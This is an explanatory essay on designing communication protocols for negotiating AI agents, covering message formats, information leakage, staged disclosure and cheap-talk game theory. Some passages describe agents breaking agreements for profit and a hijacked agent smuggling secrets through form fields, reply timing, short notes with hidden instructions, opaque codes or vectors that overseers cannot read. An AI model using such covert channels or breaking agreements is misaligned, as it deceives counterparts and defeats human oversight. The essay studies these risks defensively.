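Agents can also develop conventions without a dictionary. City St George's' *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* describes experiments with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a shared list and received a reward if the names matched or a penalty if they didn't. Shared conventions emerged even though each agent remembered only some of its own recent rounds. Such conventions help agents coordinate, but outsiders have no dictionary for interpreting them.

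Restricting the vocabulary doesn't prevent this. In *From Signals to Structure*, a 2026 study of how agents develop shared codes, a sender could use only a few letters, in messages of a fixed length. The instructions told the sender to keep using the same code for the same object, and in a sample message "A B A" stood for a small red circle. A validator could confirm that "A B A" was a legal message, but a person reading it couldn't tell what it meant. Arden's form is readable because its entries are ordinary words with published definitions, though two agents could still give those words a second, private meaning.

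A message that everyone understands may still be false. If Brook needed eleven months, its agent could still send a valid "yes". A message may also be honest but out of date. In a game that Chu and colleagues set up, agents carried wood, sand and stone to warehouses with limited space. One agent reported that a warehouse had room for four units of sand. Three rounds later, a teammate carrying four units was at the warehouse and could see that it had no room for sand. The teammate assumed its own display was delayed, trusted the earlier report and tried to unload, which failed. Putting a time on every message would help here only if the agents also had a rule to trust a fresh observation over an older report.

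### Agreements that agents reach and then drop

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) examined what happens when agents with partly conflicting goals talk freely. Two agents shared a pool of resources, such as wood and stone. Each earned points by completing private projects that needed particular mixtures of these resources. After exchanging up to five messages each, they submitted their purchases separately. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing for that round.

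The study covered 720 four-round games, played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. It used only problems that each model could solve alone when given all the information, so the failures came from the interaction, not the arithmetic.

When the agents' goals conflicted most, they earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward with conversation and 18.0% without it. But even with conversation, 15.7% of all rounds ended with the agents asking for more than the pool held. Yao and colleagues identify four things that went wrong.

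| Failure | What the agents did | How it showed up |
|---|---|---|
| Missing history | Started again with a partner that remembered nothing | The share of rounds with the best joint outcome fell by 7.7 points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though not for Claude |
| Anchoring | Stuck to an early plan | After a round that went safely but could have gone better, they repeated it unchanged 29.2% of the time |
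| Equal splits | Divided a resource evenly without asking who needed it | This happened in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those missed the best outcome |
| Lost references | Agreed on quantities and then asked for others | A language model found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds that exceeded the supply |

The last figure is the least reliable, because the labelling model agreed only moderately with human readers. Still, the researchers read some transcripts themselves and saw how such failures happen. In some, the agent that proposed a split later worked out its purchases from scratch, as if it had never made the proposal. In others, it noticed a more profitable option after the other agent had accepted, and took that instead.

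The agents submitted their purchases as structured data. A validator that checked only the format of each submission would not have detected purchases that broke an agreement.

Giving the agents more information solved only some of these problems. In another 120 games, Qwen and GPT-5 mini saw each other's complete project lists before they talked. Rounds that exceeded the supply fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and unhelpful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. But the share of rounds with the best outcome went from 52.9% to 50.0%, anchoring rose from 23.1% to 46.7%, and abandoned agreements hardly changed. Full information seems to have helped the agents reach a plan quickly, but they then stopped looking for a better one.

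Arden and Brook's form should therefore record agreements as well as facts. One method is to number every proposal, require the *confirm* message to cite that number, and have software copy the agreed figures into whatever the agents sign next. An agent could still back out, but only by visibly changing a figure. Yao and colleagues recommend this general kind of support but have not tested it. The method should work better on agents that forget what they agreed to than on agents that back out for profit.

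### Counting what a message can carry

Four acts, three facts, two values and two statuses can combine in 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 ways. The expressiveness of a format, or the range of distinct things it can say, has a ceiling in bits:

log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits per message.

The true figure is a little lower, because questions and refusals leave the value and status blank. That leaves three questions, three refusals, twelve answers and twelve confirmations, or 30 messages and 4.9 bits. A free-form message of 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has a much higher ceiling:

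200 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 3,100 bits.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so ordinary prose carries far less information. But an agent tricked into leaking secrets doesn't have to write ordinary prose.

Suppose Brook's agent has hijacked Arden's agent to learn Arden's reservation value, which could be any of 200 figures. In free text, a single message can contain the number. With the form, the hijacked agent would have to encode it in the fields. Its reply to a question about delivery can be only one of five messages: a provisional yes, a final yes, a provisional no, a final no, or a refusal. Each reply therefore carries at most 2.3 bits, so the agent would need four such replies to identify one figure from 200. The limit on repeated questions matters because each extra reply can leak more of the number.

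These ceilings apply to averages, and a single answer can reveal more. In the earlier example, learning that the project was unprofitable leaked 1.5 bits about Brook's reservation value, although "yes" or "no" carries at most one. "Yes" left 130 of the 200 possible figures and "no" left 70, so Arden's average chance of guessing the figure after hearing the answer is

(130/200 × 1/130) + (70/200 × 1/70) = 2/200.

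That is exactly twice the original chance of 1/200, which is a leak of one bit. "No" leaks more than one bit because it is the less likely answer, and "yes" leaks less. A firm in an unusual position can therefore reveal more by answering a yes-or-no question than the format's ceiling suggests.

The count also covers only what the message contains. If Brook's agent can distinguish sixteen delays before Arden's reply, the timing can carry another four bits. Silence can also reveal information. If Arden's agent usually answers within a minute but doesn't answer a question about cold weather, Brook can reasonably guess that the sensors work poorly in the cold. Arden's software can send every reply at a fixed time, and send a refusal if the agent has produced nothing by then. Brook then can't tell whether the agent hesitated or refused, but it will still draw conclusions from the refusal. Limiting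 one channel also achieves little if the agents can communicate through another.

### Fixed fields, short notes and free text

A tighter format is useful only if the agents can still do the job. Chu and colleagues compared several formats on the same tasks. In the scheduling task, five agents with private calendars looked for a slot they could all make. Both versions in the table tracked which slots the group had proposed and rejected. In one, the agents negotiated in free text. In the other, they sent only typed data, starting with the broad blocks of time that suited them, then exact slots within the most popular blocks, and finally yes-or-no votes on the combined list.

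The warehouse game compared free text with a mixed format. In the mixed format, software filled in one field with the sender's position, load and plans, and another with an observation supported by the game's records. The model added one short sentence. Checks then rejected unsupported locations and invented quantities.

| Model | Scheduling success, free text → fixed fields | Tokens sent | Game score, free text → fields and a sentence | Tokens sent |
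|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 2% → 42% | 1,763 → 2,942 | 59.0 → 60.7 | 3,916 → 2,105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% → 62.5% | 1,805 → 933 | 28.6 → 30.4 | 1,984 → 1,592 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% → 63% | 572 → 905 | 59.0 → 60.1 | 2,527 → 1,857 |
| Qwen-Plus | 40% → 63.5% | 1,168 → 1,044 | 59.8 → 62.1 | 3,548 → 2,167 |

The scheduling gains are large, but they can't all be attributed to the format. The agents using fixed fields also followed a different procedure, and putting every candidate on one list before a vote would probably help people talking in plain English too. Two of the four models also sent more tokens with fixed fields than without them.

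Voting also reveals private information, which the benchmark doesn't measure. In the meeting that succeeded, all five agents voted on fifteen slots. A vote on one slot reveals only whether the agent is free then, but fifteen votes can reveal up to fifteen bits about its calendar. The coordinator that rebuilds a calendar one question at a time poses the same problem, except that here the agents answer all the questions at once. Arden and Brook could have this problem too if they voted on fifteen possible prices.

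The mixed format's gains in the game were smaller, at one to two points. Chu and colleagues ran each map five times but kept only the averages, so they don't claim that differences of this size are statistically significant. The token savings were larger, but they shrank when Chu and colleagues counted everything a model generated while deciding what to send. On that count, DeepSeek's total fell only from 4,086 to 4,063 tokens and Gemini's from 3,454 to 3,360.

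Light structure also did well on a question-answering task in which two agents each held half the evidence. The agents labelled every line as a question, a reply or a final answer, and wrote freely within each label. Across five models, they scored 0.8 to 7.4 points higher than with free text and sent 45% to 73% fewer tokens. In one free-text run, an agent answered immediately because its own documents showed no awards for one of the two candidates. In the labelled run, it asked whether its partner knew of any, learned of four and got the answer right. But the instructions for the labelled version also encouraged agents to ask for missing evidence, which may explain some of the benefit.

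All these models are small or fairly old, and stronger ones may lose less when they negotiate in free text. The benchmark's agents were also teammates, with no reason to mislead one another. The benchmark didn't test how well people could read any of the formats.

With the mixed format, Arden's agent could mention the mounting brackets to Brook's in a short note, without waiting for a new version of the form. But a 25-token note can carry up to 390 bits, about seventy times as much as the four fields, so it would account for almost all the information a malicious agent could smuggle out. The note could also contain hidden instructions to the recipient. The firms could allow notes only in stages where neither agent has access to cost figures, or have a person approve each note. Reviewing them all would take a lot of time if the agents exchange hundreds of messages.

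### When free text stops being readable

Free text may become harder for people to read if agents talk to one another for long periods, even though it looks like the most readable option. Emergence AI, a New York company, placed eighty agents in eight simulated towns for sixteen days and gave them memories, jobs, money and reputations. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture.

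According to Exame, the share of messages the researchers couldn't understand reached about 55% for Gemini agents in the first days, 50% for OpenAI agents and more than 40% for Claude agents. It was about 20% for DeepSeek agents, and messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly understandable.

The study has not been peer reviewed. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on the research, notes that the company has published the agents' profiles and settings but not yet the full transcripts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. The percentages depend heavily on how the company classified messages. A reader who sees a single message will understand less than one who has followed the town since the first day, and two readers may disagree about the same message. Exame doesn't report how many people judged each message, how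 much context they had or how often they agreed. Without those details, the 55% figure is a reason for concern but not a reliable measure of the problem.

SmarterArticles argues that the agents were compressing their messages rather than concealing them. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold read" was a check by somebody with no stake in the result, so the phrase meant that the document had survived three independent reviews. The published examples fit this explanation, although a company talking to the press may well have picked sentences it could translate. Compression would be easier to fix than concealment. Arden and Brook could require an agent to define any new term before using it, and have the validator block messages containing undefined ones.

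Length limits can make agents' messages even harder for people to read. *GlossoGen* (2026) introduces a platform for studying how agents' language changes. It comes from a project led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby, which Schmidt Sciences describes in *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). In one task, agents with a limited message budget had to convey a precise procedure, such as sounding a gentle tone near all six faces of an object for twelve seconds. In the study's examples of failed runs, from three models, the agents abbreviated English and ran out of budget. In its examples of successful runs, they used invented codes that most people would need considerable time and context to decode. Limiting the length of free-form messages to save money or reduce leakage may therefore push agents towards a language that people can't easily read. Fixed fields avoid this because they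 keep messages short without requiring agents to invent a code.

### Learned codes and vectors

Some researchers have wanted agents to invent their own language. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) reports that agents in simple simulated worlds developed a basic language to achieve goals that were best met by communicating. The same thing can happen by accident. SmarterArticles recounts that Facebook researchers trained two negotiating agents in 2017 without rewarding them for staying in English, and their messages drifted into repetitive strings that worked well in the negotiation but read like nonsense. The researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike. Agents trained on the results of a protocol are likely to drift in a similar way in every field where they can write freely.

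Latent communication goes further by doing without words. A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and one agent can pass some of these directly to another. This avoids whatever the model loses by putting its calculations into words. It also removes any realistic limit on content. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 65,536 bits, about twenty times the maximum for the 200-token message.

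A validator can check that a vector message has the right length, but it has no dictionary for looking up what the numbers mean. The sender could attach an English translation, but Brook's agent would act on the vector, and a person would have no simple way to confirm that the two matched. Models built differently also need a trained converter before they can use each other's vectors. None of the MASBench comparisons included vectors, so they don't show how much using them would improve Arden and Brook's task success. Two divisions of one company might accept the loss of oversight for a large enough gain, but rival firms would be unable to check whether the messages revealed their own cost figures.

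### What readable fields reveal

A structured format makes agents only partly interpretable, because a person can read what an agent sent but can't tell why it sent it. Arden's agent would send "decline; cold" whether the sensors fail below freezing, Arden told it to keep technical details for later, or it is holding the information back to bargain with.

Adding a field for reasons would not solve the problem, because an agent can be mistaken about its own reasons or misstate them. The agents in *From Signals to Structure* had to attach a rationale of up to twenty words to each choice of code, and those rationales could be wrong in the same way. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence AI, warns that being able to observe agents isn't the same as understanding them, which applies to tidy forms as much as to strange prose. Forms may even make overseers complacent, because a log full of "yes,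 final" looks orderly.

The best reply is that a claim can be checked without knowing the motive behind it. When Arden's agent writes "yes, final" about delivery, a program at Arden can compare the answer with the factory schedule before the message goes out. It can also search the log for other customers the agent has promised the same production time. With free-form messages, a person or another model would first have to decide what "we should be fine for spring" commits the firm to. The checks in the warehouse game also compared the agents' claims with the game's records.

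But such checks protect Arden against its own agent's mistakes and unauthorised promises. They protect Brook much less, since it can't see Arden's schedule and has no program to compare the answer with. If Arden wants its agent to say "yes" when the truth is "no", Arden's validator will let the message through, and Brook may not find out for nine months.

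## Putting the disclosures in order

The revelation principle, a standard theorem in economics, provides a good theoretical objection to having stages at all. Suppose Arden and Brook could find a mediator they both trusted completely. Each agent would privately tell the mediator its whole type, once, and the mediator would announce the result. According to the theorem, this one-step procedure can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any staged exchange, with honest reporting as an equilibrium.

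The proof starts from an equilibrium of a staged exchange, in which each agent has a strategy that fixes what it would do at every stage for every type it might have. The mediator can run these strategies for the agents. When Arden's agent reports a type, the mediator plays Arden's strategy for that type against Brook's and implements the outcome. If Arden could gain by reporting a false type, it could also have gained in the original exchange by acting as though it had that type, so the original exchange would not have been in equilibrium.

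If no formula for splitting the payment would lead the agents to complete every worthwhile project, no staged sequence of questions will either, unless the agents can provide evidence or make binding commitments.

Stages can help because perfect mediators are scarce and the theorem leaves out some practical problems. Any third party that Arden hires may also work for its competitors, and may leak what it is told. Stages let the firms manage without a mediator, or tell it less. The theorem also assumes that reporting a type takes no effort, but Arden's engineers might need a week to price the job, and that week is wasted if Brook can't deliver until next year. When talks fail partway through a staged exchange, each side has learned only part of what the other knows.

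### Why the least sensitive fact usually goes first

Suppose the project can go ahead only if the firms' delivery schedules, technical designs and price ranges all match. Each matches with probability 1/2, independently of the others. At each stage both agents disclose the same item, and the talks stop at the first mismatch. If the talks fail, each firm loses 1 unit of money for disclosing its schedule, 2 for its design and 6 for its price range. If they succeed, the disclosures cost nothing.

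| Order | Calculation | Expected loss per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 7/8 × 9 | 7.875 |
| Price, design, schedule | 7/8 × 6 + 3/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 1 | 6.125 |
| Schedule, design, price | 7/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6 | 2.375 |

The talks fail with probability 7/8, always after the first fact has been disclosed. The second fact is disclosed only if the first matched, so it adds to the loss with probability 3/8. The third adds to the loss with probability 1/8, when the first two match and the last does not.

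Since only one attempt in eight ends in a deal, a firm needs a deal worth 8 × 7.875 = 63 to justify disclosing everything at once. Disclosing the most sensitive fact first lowers this to 49, and disclosing the least sensitive first lowers it to 19. Staging also takes less work, because each firm establishes and sends an average of 1.75 facts instead of three.

A perfect mediator would still do better. If it announced only that the project had failed, each agent would lower its estimate of the chance that, say, the price ranges matched from 1/2 to 3/7, and would learn nothing else. But stages also help when the mediator is imperfect. A mediator that asks for everything always holds information worth 9 to each firm, while one that asks in the best order and stops at the first mismatch holds 3.5 on average.

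Sensitivity alone doesn't settle the order when some facts are more likely to match than others. Let *c* be the cost of disclosing a fact and *q* the probability that it fails to match, and compare two facts, *i* and *j*, that come one after the other. Swapping them doesn't change the chance that everything matches, so it doesn't change how often a deal cancels the costs. It changes only how often the firm discloses each fact. With *i* first, the firm discloses *i* whenever the talks get that far, and *j* only if *i* matched. The expected exposure is therefore

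*i* first: cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)cⱼ

*j* first: cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)cᵢ

Putting *i* first is better when cᵢqⱼ < cⱼqᵢ, which is the same as

cᵢ ÷ qᵢ < cⱼ ÷ qⱼ.

The best order ranks facts by cost divided by probability of mismatch, lowest first. In any order that breaks this rule, some fact comes immediately before one with a lower ratio, and swapping the two improves the order.

Suppose nearly all firms in the industry work to the same schedule, so schedules conflict only 5% of the time. The schedule's ratio is then 1/0.05 = 20, compared with 4 for the design and 12 for the price range. Although the schedule is the least sensitive fact, it should go last because it rarely reveals that a deal is impossible. This order has an expected loss of about 3.1, compared with 3.6 if the schedule goes first.

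If running a stage also uses resources, such as the engineers' week, the designer can add them to *c*. The rule assumes that the facts are independent. If slow firms also tend to be expensive, a match on schedules changes the odds of a match on price, and the designer has to compare whole sequences instead of ranking the facts separately.

### When exposure depends on what the counterpart believes

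Treating the harm from each disclosure as fixed is a simplification, because a rival learns little from hearing what it already expected. *To reveal or not to reveal* (Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed, 2018) models two agents, such as firms considering a merger, that want to find out whether their types match while telling a non-matching partner as little as possible. The penalty depends on how accurate the partner's beliefs become. When signalling is limited, every type prefers the same protocol, in which the agents reveal their traits one at a time in an order that depends on how sensitive each trait is.

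A trait's rarity doesn't affect where it belongs in the order because, according to Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed, two effects offset each other. Revealing a rare trait gives away more information at once, but it also screens out more of the partners who would otherwise go on to learn about other traits.

The ratio rule shows how the two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose that a fraction *f* of firms share Arden's design, and that a mismatched partner harms Arden in proportion to the probability it puts on the truth. Disclosure raises that probability from *f* to 1. If the design's sensitivity is *s*, disclosing it costs *s*(1 − *f*). But the chance that the partner's design doesn't match is also 1 − *f*, so the ratio is

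*s*(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*) = *s*.

In one example, two traits each have a sensitivity of 10. A tenth of firms share the first, and six-tenths share the second. Disclosing the rare trait adds an exposure of 9, and disclosing the common one adds 4. The expected exposure is 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 with the rare trait first, and 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4 with the common trait first.

Firms can agree on an order more easily because rarity doesn't matter. If it did, a firm with an unusual design would want a different order from everyone else, and asking for it would suggest that its design was unusual.

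But the cancellation depends on how the firms measure harm. Suppose they counted leakage in bits, as Xie and Li do for their disclosure budgets. For two equally sensitive traits, revealing the rare one would leak 3.3 bits and revealing the common one 0.7. Dividing by the chances of a mismatch gives 3.7 and 1.8, so the firms should disclose the common trait first. A designer who wants to ignore rarity therefore needs a reason to think harm rises in proportion to the counterpart's belief.

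### Who chooses the order, and who speaks first

Both firms had the same costs in the example, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose Brook publishes its rates, so disclosing its price range costs it only 1, but disclosing its schedule costs it 6 because the schedule would show that it is short of engineers. The order that was best for Arden (schedule, design, price) is now the worst for Brook, with an expected loss of 2.375 for Arden and 6.125 for Brook.

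Starting with the design reduces the firms' combined loss from 8.5 to 7. If the schedule comes next, Arden loses 2.875 and Brook loses 4.125. If price comes next, those losses are reversed. The firms could toss a coin to decide which comes second. But if Arden's agent proposes the usual order, with the delivery question first, Brook's agent may accept because the question looks harmless. Each firm should therefore work out its own losses before it agrees to a standard sequence.

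The agent that speaks second at a stage also has an advantage, because it can compare the first agent's answer with its own fact and leave without disclosing anything if they don't match. With the original costs for both firms, the expected losses are as follows.

| Who speaks first | Arden's loss | Brook's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, at every stage | 2.375 | 2.375 |
| Arden, at every stage | 2.375 | 0.625 |
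| Arden on schedule and design, Brook on price | 1.625 | 1.375 |

Taking turns lowers the combined loss from 4.75 to 3, and the last arrangement splits it almost evenly. This works only for facts with many possible values. If the question is whether a firm can deliver in nine months, and Arden says yes, Brook reveals its answer by leaving.

The agent that speaks second can also tailor its answer. After hearing Arden's schedule, Brook's agent can claim to have the same one and keep the talks going. Sealed answers that the agents open together would prevent this, but they bring back the higher combined loss.

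### How much to disclose at each step

Disclosing the price range does the most damage, so the firms might disclose it in two steps, first as a wide band and then exactly. Suppose that disclosing the band causes a loss of 2 and reveals four in five of the mismatches, and that disclosing the exact range afterwards adds a loss of 4. Once the talks reach price, the expected loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3 if the firms disclose the exact range straight away, and 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.4 if they use two steps. The talks reach price only a quarter of the time, so the extra step lowers the expected loss for the whole exchange from 2.375 to 1.975.

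Adding steps eventually stops helping. Disclosing a band so wide that nearly every pair of firms would match on it gives away some information but rarely ends the talks. Each step also takes time and gives the agents another chance to misunderstand each other.

### When to stop

Stopping at the first mismatch is a sensible rule, but an agent may also need to stop when everything has matched so far. It should continue only if the next stage is worth the risk, which depends partly on what it has already disclosed.

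Suppose the schedules and designs have matched, so each firm has already exposed information worth 3, and a deal would be worth *g* to it. If a firm stops now, it loses 3. If it discloses its price range, it has an even chance of gaining *g* and an even chance of losing 9. Going on is better if

*g*/2 − 9/2 > −3, or *g* > 3.

A firm that faced the same final stage but had disclosed nothing before it would need *g* to be more than 6. The first firm is right to count its earlier losses, because a deal would cancel them. But this lets a counterpart draw an agent in with easy questions, since answering each one makes it more reasonable to answer the next. An agent that decides stage by stage may end up in talks it should never have started. A firm can guard against this by estimating the value of the whole exchange at the start and setting a limit on total exposure that its agent can't raise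 by itself.

The protocol must also specify what an agent says when it ends the talks. A detailed explanation might help the other side fix the problem, for instance by moving its schedule forward a month, but it also discloses more. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises servers to give the same response whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it, so that a refusal doesn't reveal which is the case. Arden and Brook could likewise use one fixed message whenever they end the talks, although the stage at which they stopped would still show which fact caused the problem.

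### Quitting after the last useful fact

An agent may also leave because it already has the information it wanted. Suppose the first two facts have matched and Arden's agent discloses its price range first. Brook's agent sees that the ranges match. It can disclose its own range and close a deal worth *g*, or it can leave and use what it knows about Arden to win later bids. If Brook gains whatever Arden loses, leaving brings Brook 9, minus the 3 it loses from its own earlier disclosures, for a net gain of 6. Brook therefore does better by finishing only if *g* is more than 6.

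So a firm that badly wants the deal has little temptation to quit. The danger comes from a counterpart that places little value on the deal or never wanted it. Brook's earlier disclosures work like a deposit that it forfeits by leaving, which is a reason for both sides to disclose something of value before the most sensitive fact comes out. But a thief that has sent an invented schedule and design loses nothing by leaving.

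The problem is worse when the agents exchange only information and no deal follows. Suppose two firms each have ten records of equipment failures. A firm gains 3 from each record it receives and loses 1 from each record it shares, so swapping them all would leave each firm ahead by 20. The agents take turns sending one record at a time. After receiving the tenth record, the second agent has nothing left to gain by sending its own. The first agent expects this and withholds its tenth record. That makes the ninth record the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the eighth, and so on, until neither agent sends anything.

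Small steps help if an agent that quits loses something later. Suppose a firm caught cheating loses future business worth 1.5. Withholding the tenth record saves only 1, so the second agent sends it, and the whole exchange can go ahead. If the first agent sent all ten records together, the second agent could save 10 by sending none back, which is more than the 1.5 in lost business. The designer should therefore make each step small enough that an agent would lose more by quitting than it would save.

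The threat of losing future business doesn't deter an agent that can come back under another name, so the protocol needs to hold back something the agent wants until it has disclosed its last useful fact. For example, Arden could wait until the contract is ready to sign before disclosing its exact price range or the proof of an earlier claim.

### Stages in published designs

Agent cards in A2A already come in two stages. The first is a card at a fixed web address that anybody can read. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the version of the standard frozen in March 2026, explains that this card has to be public because new clients couldn't otherwise discover the agent. A client that proves its identity can then request an "extended" card, if the agent offers one.

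The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent show an extended card to callers who prove their identity. This card may list further skills, usage limits or settings for a particular organisation, and different callers may see different versions. It should still leave out anything an attacker could exploit if it leaked, such as internal addresses or passwords.

That caution makes sense for Arden because Brook is a rival that would easily pass an identity check. Arden is free to vary the card, and it would have to show Brook less than it shows its customers. The client must also say who it is before it learns whether the extra information is useful. For a firm that is quietly looking for partners, its identity may be the most sensitive disclosure.

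The standard lets whoever builds the agent decide what the second stage contains, and it can add nothing to the first. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation, for example, describes an extended card identical to the public one. A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. Ghumare notes that the pause itself grants no permission, and that the agent can't assume a credential supplied for one pause covers later messages. This rule is useful for staged disclosure generally, because agreeing to one stage shouldn't count as agreeing to the next.

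A2A's stages depend on who is asking. Zhao and Li (2025), in *GAIA*, propose stages that depend on how much an agent has learned. Their design is for an AI agent that screens and negotiates with suppliers or job candidates on a manager's behalf. It is a detailed blueprint, and they report no experiments with it. The agent may not start bargaining until

facts learned ÷ facts required

reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.7 by default. If the agent needs six facts and knows four, the ratio is 0.67, so it has to ask another question. If it learns nothing new for two or three rounds, it tries a clearer question or refers the case to the manager.

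Zhao and Li want to stop an agent from naming a price before it understands the other side's limits. But a simple count of known facts gives every fact equal weight, so an agent can pass the threshold without knowing the one fact that would rule out a deal. They offer a weighted version for this reason. The count also depends on how the designer divides up the facts. In Zhao and Li's example of hiring a programmer, the agent passes with eight facts out of eleven, but the printed answers cover only seven unless the candidate's two programming languages count separately. With seven, the ratio would be 0.64 and the agent would have to keep asking.

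The agent first asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, subject to a limit on risk. It offers three to five possible answers, often broad bands instead of exact figures. This differs from ordering facts by cost and probability of mismatch, because a question can be very informative without ending a hopeless negotiation. If Arden could work with any of eight sensor designs, asking which one Brook prefers would give it up to three bits of information but would not rule out any partner.

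GAIA's order also favours the side that uses it. In the hiring example, the candidate discloses that they need visa sponsorship and hope for $90,000 to $110,000 before the employer's agent mentions pay. The agent is authorised to offer $80,000 to $100,000 but opens with $90,000 to $100,000, so the candidate's lowest figure becomes the bottom of the offer. The candidate might have settled for less or held out for more, but either way the employer knew the candidate's range before disclosing anything about its own.

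The employer loses some of this advantage if its agent follows another of Zhao and Li's suggestions, which is to state the approved range when a counterpart asks for more than the agent may offer. The counterpart then knows exactly how far it can push. Their safety check is meant to catch unauthorised promises, not truthful statements of the employer's limit.

If Arden and Brook both used this design, each agent would wait for the other's answers before bargaining. They would need to add a rule for taking turns, and a limit on what each may give away as well as a target for what it must learn. With three facts to compare, the default threshold would also make them disclose their price ranges before any bargaining, since two facts out of three is 67%, which is below the threshold.

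The threshold has a more basic weakness when the agents are rivals. GAIA counts a fact as known once its software is confident that it has read an answer correctly, even if the answer is false. A counterpart can therefore get Arden's agent to start bargaining by making up answers.

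## Getting truthful answers when claims cannot be checked

A counterpart has no reason to make up an answer when it wouldn't gain from doing so. If Arden can't deliver in nine months but its agent says it can, the talks continue, Arden's engineers spend a week pricing a job that will fail, and Brook sees more of Arden's figures. Arden is better off saying no, so Brook can believe the answer without checking it. That changes if Arden would collect half the payment before anyone noticed a delay. Arden then wants Brook to go ahead whatever the truth is, so its agent always says yes and Brook learns nothing from the answer.

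Many questions fall between these extremes, because the two sides want similar but not identical things.

### How a small conflict of interest blurs an answer

Suppose the firms have agreed to work together and Brook's agent is drawing up the schedule. Arden's sensors need between 0 and 100 days of testing at the customer's plant. Arden knows the number, while Brook considers every value equally likely. Brook wants to reserve exactly the time needed, and Arden wants ten extra days as a cushion.

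If Brook believed whatever figure it heard, Arden's agent would add ten days. Brook would learn to subtract ten, so Arden's agent would add twenty, and the figures would soon mean very little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in every equilibrium, a sender in this position in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

To find the ranges, we measure time in units of 100 days. Let θ be the time Arden needs and *a* the time Brook reserves. Brook's loss is (*a* − θ)² and Arden's is (*a* − θ − 0.1)², where 0.1 is Arden's bias. Suppose Arden's agent says "short" if θ is below some cutoff *c* and "long" if it is above. Brook then reserves the midpoint of the reported range, which is *c*/2 for "short" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "long".

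The cut holds only if Arden is indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly *c*. Otherwise, agents just to one side of the cut would gain by sending the wrong message. With θ at *c*, Arden wants *c* + 0.1, so that point must lie halfway between Brook's two responses:

*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 0.25 + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 0.3. Arden's agent says "short" below 30 days and "long" above, and Brook reserves 15 days or 65.

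A range of length *L* comes up with probability *L* and leaves an average squared error of *L*²/12, so Brook's expected loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 = 0.0308,

compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, if it hears nothing. That corresponds to a typical error of about 18 days instead of 29. An even split at 50 days would lower the loss to 0.0208, but Arden wouldn't keep to it. If it needed 45 days it would want 55, which is closer to the 75 days it would get for "long" than to the 25 it would get for "short".

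Three ranges are impossible at this bias of 0.1. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that the indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the total available is 1. The same rule limits the number of ranges at other biases.

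| Cushion Arden wants | Most ranges it can credibly report | Brook's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 5 days | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 10 days | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 20 days | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 25 days or more | 1, which says nothing | 0.0833 |

Allowing more precise answers therefore doesn't by itself give Brook more precise information. A field that accepts any whole number from 0 to 100 can carry 6.7 bits, but Arden's credible answer carries only 0.9. Arden's agent might use all the numbers, but every number above 30 would mean the same thing. To learn more, Brook has to ask a different question or reduce the bias, for instance by charging Arden for days it reserves but doesn't use.

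### Questions that get better answers

Arden's answers are vague because its agent can exaggerate slightly. If it could only exaggerate by a lot, it might not exaggerate at all. Suppose the sensors need exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 days, because each test cycle takes 25. Telling the truth leaves Arden ten days short of what it wants, but claiming an extra cycle gives it fifteen too many, so its agent tells the truth. Wolitzky gives a similar example and notes that agents stop being honest as the possible values get closer together.

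This works only if the true values themselves come in blocks. Printing 25-day bands on the form isn't enough. If Arden needed 20 days, it would want 30, so it would claim to be in the 25-to-50 band, whose middle is closer to 30 than the middle of its true band.

Limiting what the sender knows has the same effect. Suppose nobody knows the testing time until Arden runs a trial, which reveals only the right 25-day band. Arden's agent then reports the band honestly, because the middle of the next band is too far away. Brook's expected loss falls to 0.0052, about a sixth of what it was when Arden knew the exact number. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) turns this into a staged procedure. The recipient chooses a test, the sender privately sees the result and reports it, and the recipient chooses the next test. With the right sequence, the sender tells the truth at every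 stage. *Dynamic learning and strategic communication*, also by Ivanov, shows that in a related model the recipient can eventually learn everything. But this requires that Arden doesn't already know the answer and can't run other tests in secret, and firms usually do know such facts about their own business.

Another option is to ask for a comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The seller will praise both if the buyer asks how good each one is, but has no reason to lie about which is better, and an honest answer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Brook could likewise ask which of two sensor designs suits the plant better. Wolitzky questions how robust such answers are, because a small private preference, such as a higher margin on one design, could determine the recommendation.

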